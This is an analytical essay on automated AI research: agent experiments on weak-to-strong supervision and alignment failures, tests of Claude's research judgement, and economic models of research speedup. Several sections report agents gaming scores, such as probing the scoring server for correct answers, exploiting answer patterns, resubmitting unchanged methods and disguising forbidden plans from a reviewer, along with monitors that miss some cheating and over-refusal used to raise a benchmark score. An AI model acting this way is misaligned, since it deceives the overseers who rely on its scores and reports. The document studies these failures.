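Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the paper it had scored 0.78, well below the best. The method corrects the weak teacher's labels by comparing them with the strong model's own initial preferences, and on the production data those preferences were too faint to be useful. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured these preferences too crudely, by asking the model only for a one-word choice between A and B. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether the best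 method would work on a large model. Still, Wen and colleagues observe that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given. The 800 hours of research produced an excellent score on two small models, but Anthropic has not reported any resulting improvement to Claude.

### Attempts to game the score

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the research problem. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right. It told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge and saw whether it worked.

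Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server. For the five examples they were least sure about, they changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score went up. If it did, the new prediction was correct.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, such as ten in several hundred hours. Testing on data unlike the training data didn't help much either, because many of the shortcuts in maths and coding worked there too. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that relied on cheating. The transfer results are also reassuring, since a method developed on chat answers can't have been built around a quirk of the maths problems.

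### Why an automatic score suits agents

The agents could be wrong about most of their ideas and lose only a few hours on each, because the server's scores showed which ones had worked. A researcher without a score has to decide for herself whether a result means anything, and she can lose months if she decides wrongly. Anthropic suggests that the sheer number of attempts may make up for a lack of research taste.

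This works only if each attempt takes little compute. Nobody could try hundreds of ideas on full training runs of a frontier model, so agents would have to work on small models and hope that the results carry over. The results did not carry over in the Sonnet 4 trial.

Anthropic chose the problem because it was unusually well suited to automation, and warns that most safety problems are not so neat. It adds that safety research often involves vaguer problems than research on making models more capable. Much of the work of building Anthropic's next model has numerical goals, such as faster code or higher accuracy on a test. The experiment may therefore be a better guide to how much agents can speed up that work than to how much they can help with safety.

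*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains the danger of using agents where there is no such score. The agents' research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The company would then be confident that its next model was safe when it was not. This could happen even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone.

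### Ten measurable safety problems

In August, Anthropic researchers applied the same approach to a wider set of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

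For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They started from other agents' survey of published methods, and each new method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A method's score was again the share of a gap it closed, this time the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result on three to five public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and did not allow agents to train the model on a stronger model's answers.

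The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

How people design the score makes a big difference to the results. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), the best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened it by 12% on another. A model could also easily do well on a single benchmark for harmful requests by refusing more requests, including harmless ones.

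Even a combined score predicted behaviour only up to a point. Chen and colleagues ran simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and rated the models from 1 to 10, with lower ratings being safer. On deception, the winning method (5.7) did no better than one from the middle of the agents' ranking (5.4), though both improved on the untrained model (7.5). Results for prompt injection were similar. Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each problem, but it looks as though much of the agents' later work improved the score more than the behaviour.

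According to the paper, the methods also made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five of them. These declines passed the check because it could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic's summary nevertheless says that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with experience in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours per idea to propose a training method, and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150.

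The human researchers did not get to test their ideas. The study team implemented each proposal and scored it once it was final, so a person whose method failed because of a badly chosen setting could not fix it. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues accept that the two results are not directly comparable.

Anthropic's chart for deception makes the difference between agents and people look larger than it was. It shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%, but the 20% is the average for six researchers. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, which is the more relevant comparison for a company that can try many ideas and keep the best.

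Another experiment in the study gives better evidence of what people contribute. The agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. In a separate test on disguised harmful requests, Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas, repeated this seven times, and again found no benefit. These results cast some doubt on the April finding that different starting points help a lot, which came from one team of each kind. However, the problems were different, and the August agents had a literature survey to draw on.

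Agents seem to need little help finding a method when they have a good way to score their results and plenty of published work to build on. They mostly refined what was already known. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers.

### How much cheating the monitors caught

In August, Chen and colleagues had another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the agents' records, including their reasoning. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result.

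The true rate could be higher. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected 169 long records of AI research in which an agent had cheated, and asked models to identify the exact commands that did the cheating. Every model missed some. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. This task is harder than flagging a suspicious record, and the researchers had inserted most of the cheating themselves. Still, a monitor that misses the key command may well clear the whole record.

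### Claude Sonnet 5 trains a stronger Claude

One part of the August study comes closer than the rest to Claude building Claude. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

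This is a much better result on a production model than the April trial with Sonnet 4. However, Sonnet 5 optimised its results in the same kind of simulated conversation that the researchers used for the comparison, and the score covered only ten problems, far fewer than Anthropic's full safety training has to deal with. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks. An agent can apparently do a well-defined piece of this work in a few days, but the result does not show that it could replace the whole process.

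### Whether agents can design the score themselves

In both of Anthropic's studies, people decided what to measure and built the scoring system. Li and colleagues at Meta examined whether an agent could do this too. They asked Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model to create benchmarks for AI research agents and revise them over ten rounds. A useful benchmark has to be hard for current models without being broken or impossible.

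Working alone, the agent produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, so it was almost useless for measuring progress. With detailed instructions and a set of sources chosen by a person, the agent made a benchmark about whether authors' replies resolve the criticisms of their papers, and Opus 5 scored 66. When the agent was given a one-sentence instruction on the same subject, Opus 5 scored 83 on the resulting benchmark. For a benchmark on avoiding research ideas that had already failed, the detailed instructions made less difference, with scores of 84 and 91.

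Each benchmark had only ten tasks, so these numbers are rough. A person could also help partway through. When the agent got stuck on a benchmark about faults in training code, three specific instructions lowered Muse Spark's own score to 64, compared with 88 when the agent continued alone. All three covered how to build the tasks, since a person had already decided what the benchmark should measure. Li and colleagues expect agents to need less of this help as models improve, but write that people do not yet know how to delegate the decision about which problems are worth making difficult.

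## Comparisons of Claude's research judgement with people's

In the agents' research projects, people had already decided which problem was worth solving. Anthropic's essay counts that decision as part of research judgement, or taste, along with knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Favaro and Clark write that people still have the advantage in all of these. An employee they quote describes that advantage as "seeing the bigger picture and thinking beyond the confines of the immediate task".

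The essay's only measurement of Claude's judgement concerns a smaller decision, choosing the next step in an investigation already under way. In 64% of cases, Mythos Preview suggested a better step than the researcher had taken. But Anthropic had deliberately picked cases in which the researcher went off course.

### The next-step test

Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments, one in each session, when the researcher followed a direction that led away from the answer before the session got back on track.

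Anthropic then showed various Claude models only the work from before the detour and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude judge, which could see how the session had turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step.

Suppose a training run crashes every few hours. The researcher suspects the newest code, spends an afternoon reading it and finds nothing wrong. She then compares the machines and discovers that every crash happened on the same one. The models would be shown only the part of the session before she opened the code. A model would beat her if it suggested comparing the machines instead of reading the code.

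Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic's chart also marks a "practical ceiling", the result of an ideal answer by a model that had seen the whole session. A model without that knowledge couldn't be expected to reach the ceiling, because some detours look sensible until their results come in.

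With 129 moments, the sampling error is about 8 points either way on each score, so Mythos Preview's true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 72%. It won about 17 more moments than Opus 4.5, a gain of 13 points. If the two models had faced different moments, the margin of error on that gain would be about 12 points, which only just rules out no improvement. They faced the same moments, which usually makes a comparison more precise, but Anthropic has not published the results for each moment, which are needed to calculate the margin. Mythos Preview is probably better at this than Opus 4.5, but it is hard to say by how much.

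The choice of sessions may also exaggerate the improvement. The researchers were working with Claude, often Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 in January and February. If the model in use had steered a researcher away from a detour, that moment would not be in the test. The test therefore contains moments when the model in use had failed to help, which puts those models at a disadvantage against later ones.

### Moments when the researcher chose well

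Favaro and Clark warn that the test "isn't a like-for-like comparison" between the judgement of models and people. A club player shown only positions in which a chess grandmaster had blundered would find a better move in many of them, but would still lose a match against the grandmaster.

In a footnote, Anthropic reports a second test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. In this test, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic ran it to check whether the judge was biased towards Claude, but the result also helps show what would happen if Claude made all the decisions.

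If researchers choose poorly at a share *p* of moments, Claude's overall win rate is 0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*). Claude would win half the time only if they chose poorly at about two moments in three (*p* ≈ 0.68). If they chose poorly at one moment in four, Claude would win 31% of the time.

Anthropic doesn't say how often its researchers choose poorly, but two-thirds of the time seems far too high for professionals. So a researcher who always followed Mythos Preview's suggestions would probably do worse than one who followed her own judgement.

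The 68% break-even point is rough, since sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 50% to 85%. The 20% is for "the models" in general, and Mythos Preview may have done better than the rest. If it won 30% of the good moments, it would break even when 59% of moments were poor. Both sets of moments also leave out the many real decisions that are neither clear mistakes nor clearly strong moves.

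Claude could still be very useful as an adviser. If one moment in four were poor, it would have the better idea 31% of the time, and a researcher who could recognise those ideas would gain a lot by asking. But the judge knew how the session ended, and the researcher would have to recognise the better ideas without knowing that.

### Hindsight and the Claude judge

A detour can be a good decision even when it finds nothing. If the newest code causes 70% of crashes like the one in the example, the researcher was right to read it first, even though the fault was elsewhere. A judge who knows where the fault was may count the detour against her, and may also give Claude credit for a lucky guess.

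Hindsight probably has the opposite effect when the researcher chose well. Her step led towards the answer, so a different step looks worse, even if it would have led there too. Both results may therefore be further from 50% than they should be. If hindsight exaggerates them in the same proportion, the break-even point stays at 68%, but each of Claude's wins and losses is weaker evidence of its judgement.

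The judge also saw how the researcher's step turned out, but nobody carried out Claude's suggestion, so any flaws that would only have appeared in practice stayed hidden. The models had a disadvantage too, because the researcher may have known things that were not in the session, such as what a colleague had tried the week before.

The 20% result shows that the judge doesn't always prefer what Claude writes, but it could still have a milder preference, such as for a fully explained plan over a researcher's hurried instruction. Such a preference would matter more for the comparison with people than for the comparison between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

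Favaro and Clark consider the test relevant because daily research work is largely a series of decisions about what to do next. This is true of much debugging and analysis. But in every session somebody had already decided that the crash or the poor score was worth investigating, so the test mostly measures whether Claude notices that an approach is not working. It gives little evidence of whether Claude would pick the right problem.

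### Choosing between research proposals

A later study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), came closer to that question by testing whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Nobody carried out the proposals, so an answer counted as correct if it matched the preference of an experienced researcher. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched that preference for 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

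The study started with 93 proposals that researchers wrote for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have led to them. One question was what research would help when a model's defences do well on prompt injection tests but novel attacks still succeed in real use. Opus 4.6 then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions. The test used only these proposals by Claude, so the task is similar to that of a researcher who has asked Claude for ideas and has to choose one.

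Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read the proposals for each question. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and found that 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence.

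The final test includes only those confident preferences for which the researcher's scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. The 77% therefore applies to the clearest cases, not to research proposals in general. TASTE favours people because it uses pairs about which an expert felt sure, whereas Anthropic's next-step test favours Claude because it used moments when people had made mistakes.

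### How little the scores separate the models

The study tested 19 models, whose scores ranged from about 41% to 60%. If 19 models all guessed on 92 pairs, the best would typically get about 60% and the worst about 40%. The overall results therefore look much as they would if none of the models had any research judgement. This comparison is approximate because the models' errors are not independent and some proposals appear in several pairs.

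Some results suggest that Fable 5 did better than chance. Its score rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the maximum, and it improved by a similar amount when it scored one proposal at a time. It also got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. But that implies it got only about four right of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question.

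Baig and colleagues have an explanation for this. They had told the researchers to judge whether a proposal was good research rather than focus on how well it answered its question. The models saw the same instruction but often chose the proposal that answered the question better. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Part of the gap between models and people may therefore come from the models misunderstanding the task, which should be easier to fix than poor judgement.

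A more basic weakness is that some models changed their answers when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order, with their stated probabilities moving by up to 25 percentage points. This suggests that their answers did not reflect much of a judgement about either proposal.

A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time or resources for a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote relatively little reasoning and could not search the web. Real funding decisions get more thought. With more time, the experts might agree more often, and the models might find the earlier work that some of the researchers didn't know about.

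Even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict what experts prefer. If the experts are wrong about a proposal, a model with better judgement loses a point. Finding out who was right would mean carrying out both proposals, which could take months for each pair. In the next-step test, at least the outcome of the path the researcher took is known.

Good judgement of research proposals also doesn't seem to come automatically with other abilities. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on TASTE. The test has so few pairs that either model could be about 10 points better than its score, but that would still be well below the researchers' score.

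### Whether progress depends on judgement

Favaro and Clark argue that Claude can speed up AI progress even if people always have to choose the problems, because most progress is incremental. They suppose that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it is 5% and Claude does everything else, one person could in principle direct 20 times as much work as before.

But a decision that takes 5% of the time can determine whether the other 95% is worth anything. Favaro and Clark say that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still takes computing power. They also report an "explosion of new ideas" and tools at Anthropic, far more than the company has the capacity to pursue. Judgement therefore becomes more valuable as experiments take less work to run. If a team has enough chips for ten large experiments and already has 200 ideas, another 200 from Claude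 will help only if somebody can pick out the good ones.

When experiments are small enough to run in bulk, a team can try all 200 ideas and keep whatever works, as the agents did with small models in April. The strength of Favaro and Clark's argument therefore depends on how much progress comes from such experiments and how often the results hold for large models. They write that large-scale research progress is "mostly a function of tools and resources", but they offer no data on either point.

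Favaro and Clark also suggest that Claude's judgement may improve. Models once could not explain why a joke was funny, work out what another person believes, or solve linguistic riddles, but they became good at all three. Research taste might be "just another AI capability" of this kind. But Favaro and Clark say it is unclear whether today's training methods could produce good judgement, and they give the lack of it as one possible reason progress could stall.

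The comparison with jokes is encouraging but imperfect. Most people can tell whether an explanation of a joke is right, so a company can easily collect reliable feedback for training. Reliable feedback on research proposals is harder to collect, because experts often disagree about the same proposal and the results may take months to arrive. Baig and colleagues also showed models examples of the researchers' preferences, which helped some models but not others. The models often drew crude rules from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

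Anthropic has a source of better feedback in its records of thousands of investigations whose outcomes it knows. It could turn those records into training examples, as it turned some of them into a test. That would probably teach Claude more about when to abandon an approach than about which problem to choose, since a record of one project doesn't show what the team would have achieved with another.

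### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic's measurements of September 2026 show how much of this work the company delegates in practice. The Chinese news article *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, by 杨, reports that the levels of automation follow a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The share of work that Claude did at the "AI leads" level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

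Claude collaborated on roughly 90% of the work, including this 26%, so in about two-thirds of the work it collaborated but did not lead. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

These figures don't measure judgement directly, because a person still chooses the tasks that Claude leads. A rising share probably means both that Claude makes better decisions along the way and that staff have learned which tasks they can safely hand over.

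Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a similar picture in its *Technical primer* of 30 November. AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects at AI companies, but people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extended the trend in Anthropic's data in November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his conclusion that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Todd adds that other methods give similar dates.

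The dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August would reach half of the work in February 2027 and all of it about a year later. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, and one through the same two points would pass 90% by February 2027. Growth could also slow sooner, because staff presumably hand over the most suitable tasks first and keep the ones that need the most judgement.

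Todd's second date, for full automation, also assumes that Claude will work at the autonomous level. Even if Claude led all of the research, people would still be choosing its tasks. Its share at the autonomous level was zero in August, so there is no trend to extend. The work Claude leads has risen rapidly, which is a reason to expect some autonomous work to follow, but judging by its scores on TASTE, Claude would probably not yet choose that work well.

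## Economic models of how far more code speeds up research

Besides writing code, researchers at an AI company plan experiments, wait for results, argue about what the results mean and decide what to try next. If Claude multiplied their code output by eight and left the rest of their work unchanged, their research would speed up by far less than eight times. The size of the speedup depends on how much of their job used to be coding, and on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of the other work.

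### Amdahl's law

Anthropic's essay invokes Amdahl's law, which gives a simple first answer. If coding takes up a share *p* of the work and becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding. If she starts coding eight times as fast, the coding takes 2.5 hours and the whole week's work takes 22.5, so she works 1.78 times as fast overall. Even if code appeared instantly, the other 20 hours of work would remain, so she could at most double her pace.

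Amdahl's law assumes that she keeps doing the same mix of work. She would then do 1.78 times as much of everything, including writing code. But Anthropic's eightfold figure measures how much code people merged, not how fast they wrote it. To merge eight times as much, its staff must have changed the mix and now produce far more code for every hour of thinking or discussion. We can't use Amdahl's law to work out what that extra code is worth.

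### Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift

METR's Thomas Kwa addressed this question in a July 2026 note that estimates "researcher uplift", which Redwood Research calls serial labour acceleration. An uplift of 2 means that AI helps the company as much as if every researcher worked twice as fast at everything. Kwa stresses that the assumptions and conclusion are his own and that others at METR disagree.

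His starting point is the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input:

research output = (code)^*β* × (other work)^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If the amount of other work stays the same and the amount of code grows by a factor *M*, the uplift is

*U* = *M*^*β*

With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, that is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

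This is higher than Amdahl's 1.78 because extra code can partly substitute for other work, whereas under Amdahl's law it is useless unless the other work grows with it. A researcher who thinks no faster may still learn more if she can test six versions of an idea instead of one. In this formula, every doubling of code adds 41% to her output, with no ceiling.

Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he writes that a more thorough analysis should vary it. The choice greatly affects the uplift, which would be 1.87 if coding took 30% of the time and 4.29 if it took 70%. The uplift would be below 2 if coding took less than a third of the time.

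### When code can or can't replace other work

Cobb-Douglas fixes how easily code can replace other work, so Kwa also tried a more general formula in which this "elasticity of substitution", *σ*, can be adjusted. When *σ* is low, code and other work are complements, and more of one is little use without more of the other. When it is high, they are substitutes, and more of one can make up for less of the other. Amdahl's law is the extreme case in which *σ* is zero.

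This hardly changes the answer, because the amount of code is already known. If code and other work are complements, sensible researchers who can code faster will move time from coding to whatever is holding them up. To merge eight times as much code in the little coding time left, they must have become enormously faster at it with Claude's help. That speedup also frees many hours for other work. If the two are substitutes, researchers will spend much more of their time coding. Much of the eightfold rise then comes from longer hours of coding, so Claude's help per hour must have been modest. In both cases the uplift is close to 2.8.

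| Elasticity of substitution (*σ*) | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

The close agreement is partly luck, because the two effects cancel almost exactly when code output has grown by a factor of about 7.4, which is near 8. If output reached twenty times the old level, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.4 with *σ* at 0.5 and 6.0 with *σ* at 2. Kwa's method will therefore become less precise as Anthropic's code count rises.

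Kwa also uses the eightfold rise to rule out that code and other work are strong complements. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, nobody would have reason to produce more than twice as much. He considers it implausible that researchers code more than 23 times as fast or spend less than 17% of their time coding, so he puts *σ* at 0.5 or more.

This step relies on researchers dividing their time in the way that produces the most research. Someone who is confident that code can't replace thinking so easily could instead conclude that people at Anthropic write more code than their research needs. Kwa points out that data on how staff now spend their hours would help. If they spend 80% of their time directing coding agents, that fits the bottom half of the table, though they might also be doing it because they enjoy it.

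### Routine code and high-stakes code

Claude probably speeds up writing a throwaway plotting script much more than writing the code that controls a large training run, which people have to check carefully. The discussion so far has ignored this difference. Kwa models it by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assuming that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. Under this assumption, if Claude makes someone 27 times as fast at low-stakes code, it makes them three times as fast at high-stakes code.

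Suppose half of all coding time went to low-stakes code before AI. If the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code, an eightfold rise in total lines implies that people write low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. Most of the new lines are low-stakes, and the uplift falls to 2.49. Kwa considers 30% to 90% a plausible range for the low-stakes share, which gives an uplift between 2.66 and 2.33. The cube root is assumed rather than measured, but the correction is surely in the right direction.

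### What could bring the uplift below 2

If half the time is spent on coding, the simple formula gives an uplift of 2 when useful code grows fourfold. It would therefore give less than a doubling only if the eightfold count were inflated by more than a factor of two. Wordier code alone might account for almost that much inflation. With the correction from METR's early trial, output has grown 4.4 times instead of eight, and the version with routine and high-stakes code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

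Low-value code could lower it further, but Kwa's formulas already assume that each additional line is worth less than the one before. A further discount is justified only if people write even more low-value code than the formulas predict, for instance because company policy or fun leads them to spend their time badly. Kwa finds this plausible but doubts that the effect is large enough.

His colleague Nate Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa reads too much into a single metric. Rush commented on a draft that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 2.5 times as much real code, and "then the argument falls apart". Kwa's simple formula would turn 2.5 into an uplift of about 1.6, close to Redwood Research's low-confidence guess of 1.55. Both numbers are rough, so their agreement doesn't prove much,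 but Rush's discounts for wordiness and low-value code aren't extreme.

Anthropic's count of code covers its whole codebase, including the products it builds for paying customers as well as its models. Kwa acknowledges that if the increase were concentrated in non-research jobs, research would have sped up less than he estimates.

Kwa also assumes that AI helps only with code, which is clearly too pessimistic, since Claude also reads logs and analyses results. If it made the other half of the job 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa thinks the uplift from coding agents is probably above 2 and gives about 2.5 as a reasonable central figure, roughly a third of the multiple for lines of code. From the same line count, the estimate could be as low as about 1.6 with Rush's discounts or as high as about 3.2 with help on other work, even before allowing for doubt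 about the share of time spent coding.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Suppose the uplift really is 2.83. Anthropic's research would still not move 2.83 times as fast, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and Claude's help with code doesn't give them any more chips. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research combines the two inputs in another Cobb-Douglas formula:

speed of AI R&D = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45

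If both inputs double, R&D goes twice as fast. If researchers work 2.83 times as fast and the other input stays the same, R&D goes 1.77 times as fast. To double the speed of R&D through labour alone, researchers would have to work 3.52 times as fast. Kwa uses these weights and guesses that Anthropic could reach that speedup within a year or so.

Greenblatt's calculation includes a step that Kwa leaves out. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and a third to larger training runs. Faster researchers improve the algorithms sooner, but they don't make the training runs grow faster. An R&D speed-up of 1.77 therefore becomes an overall speed-up of about 1.5, and doubling the pace of AI progress requires an uplift of about 5.3. Anthropic's safety threshold refers to that pace, so 5.3 seems the better number to compare with it.

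| Researcher uplift | Where the figure comes from | Speed of AI R&D | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Redwood Research's guess | 1.27× | 1.18× |
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate | 1.66× | 1.44× |
| 2.83 | Kwa's basic formula | 1.77× | 1.51× |
| 3.52 | needed to double R&D | 2.00× | 1.67× |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff poll | 2.14× | 1.76× |
| 5.3 | needed to double progress | 2.50× | 2.00× |

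The weights are informed guesses. Greenblatt also finds it somewhat plausible that labour's weight is 0.7, or only 0.3. A true fourfold uplift would speed up progress by 2.1 times at the higher weight, which crosses Anthropic's threshold, but by only 1.3 times at the lower one, which falls well short of it.

Fixed weights may also be the wrong description. If researchers and chips are strong complements, each further gain in researchers' speed will matter less, because the queue for chips will get longer. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this relationship with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the model, and a later paper that both co-authored calls the findings inconclusive.

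### The staff's fourfold gain and Anthropic's statement on pace

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain among its staff. It also said, as quoted by Kwa, that AI's effect was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the company's pace of progress. Both statements can be true, since the first is about people's output and the second is about the company's progress.

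Anthropic gives much the same explanation. A company has to test promising ideas at scale, which takes computing power, and returns diminish as it puts more effort into research. Anthropic combined the fourfold gain with its own estimate of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output and got a multiplier below 2. It wrote that the gain would have to be roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold, for the multiplier to reach 2.

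Anthropic did not publish the estimate behind this, but the 40-fold figure allows a rough inference. If the speed of progress is proportional to uplift raised to a fixed power, that power must be about 0.19 for a 40-fold uplift to double the speed. A fourfold uplift would then make progress only 1.3 times as fast.

Greenblatt is very sceptical that a 40-fold uplift would only double the speed of progress. His formula implies that it would make progress more than five times as fast, and he understands that in the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, an uplift of about 8 is enough for a doubling. He suggests that Anthropic may have meant only that progress will double at around the time the result of its informal poll reaches 40. If Anthropic does believe that a real 40-fold uplift would only double progress, he argues, it should publish its reasoning or show it to outside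 reviewers, because the company uses this model to decide how dangerous the situation is.

With Greenblatt's central weights, a true fourfold uplift gives a speed-up of about 1.75, which is below 2 but hardly "well short" of it. Anthropic's statement is easier to accept if the staff overestimated their gains. Kwa's uplift figure of 2.5 gives a speed-up of 1.44, and Redwood Research's 1.55 gives one under 1.2. So the poll and the card probably differ both because computing power limits what faster researchers can achieve and because the researchers are not really four times as fast.

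Anthropic's experience with individual discoveries is consistent with this. In the first weeks of internal use, several people claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it followed up only on positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that people underrated.

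Kwa warns against taking much comfort from a figure below 2, because Anthropic's threshold counts only the acceleration that AI causes, and the company's computing power is growing too. He estimates that compute triples every year, which alone multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year. If compute grew eightfold in two years and researcher uplift reached 3.52, AI by itself would double the speed of R&D, and the extra compute would bring the total to 5.1 times the original speed. The calculation doesn't account for improvements getting harder to find, so actual progress would speed up by less.

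### Whether the acceleration compounds

Favaro and Clark write that AI has made Anthropic faster and that, even if Claude never develops good research taste, "a conservative reading of our evidence still implies compounding acceleration". Their reason is that each person who sets directions can now steer far more work.

That is a good reason to expect faster research, but a company that rises to 1.5 times its old pace and stays there has accelerated only once. The gain can compound only if faster research produces models that speed up research again, and if their extra help outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

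Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this happens. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In their model, research improves "algorithmic efficiency", meaning that a company needs less compute to train a model of a given ability. Better algorithms yield more capable models, and more capable models add to the research effort. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on three quantities multiplied together:

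(return to research) × (gain in research effort from more capable models) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research from the recent past, when algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. That gives a return of 1, meaning that each time efficiency doubles, research effort also has to double to keep progress going at the same rate. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale, and estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Those 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which requires an increase of roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the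 condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

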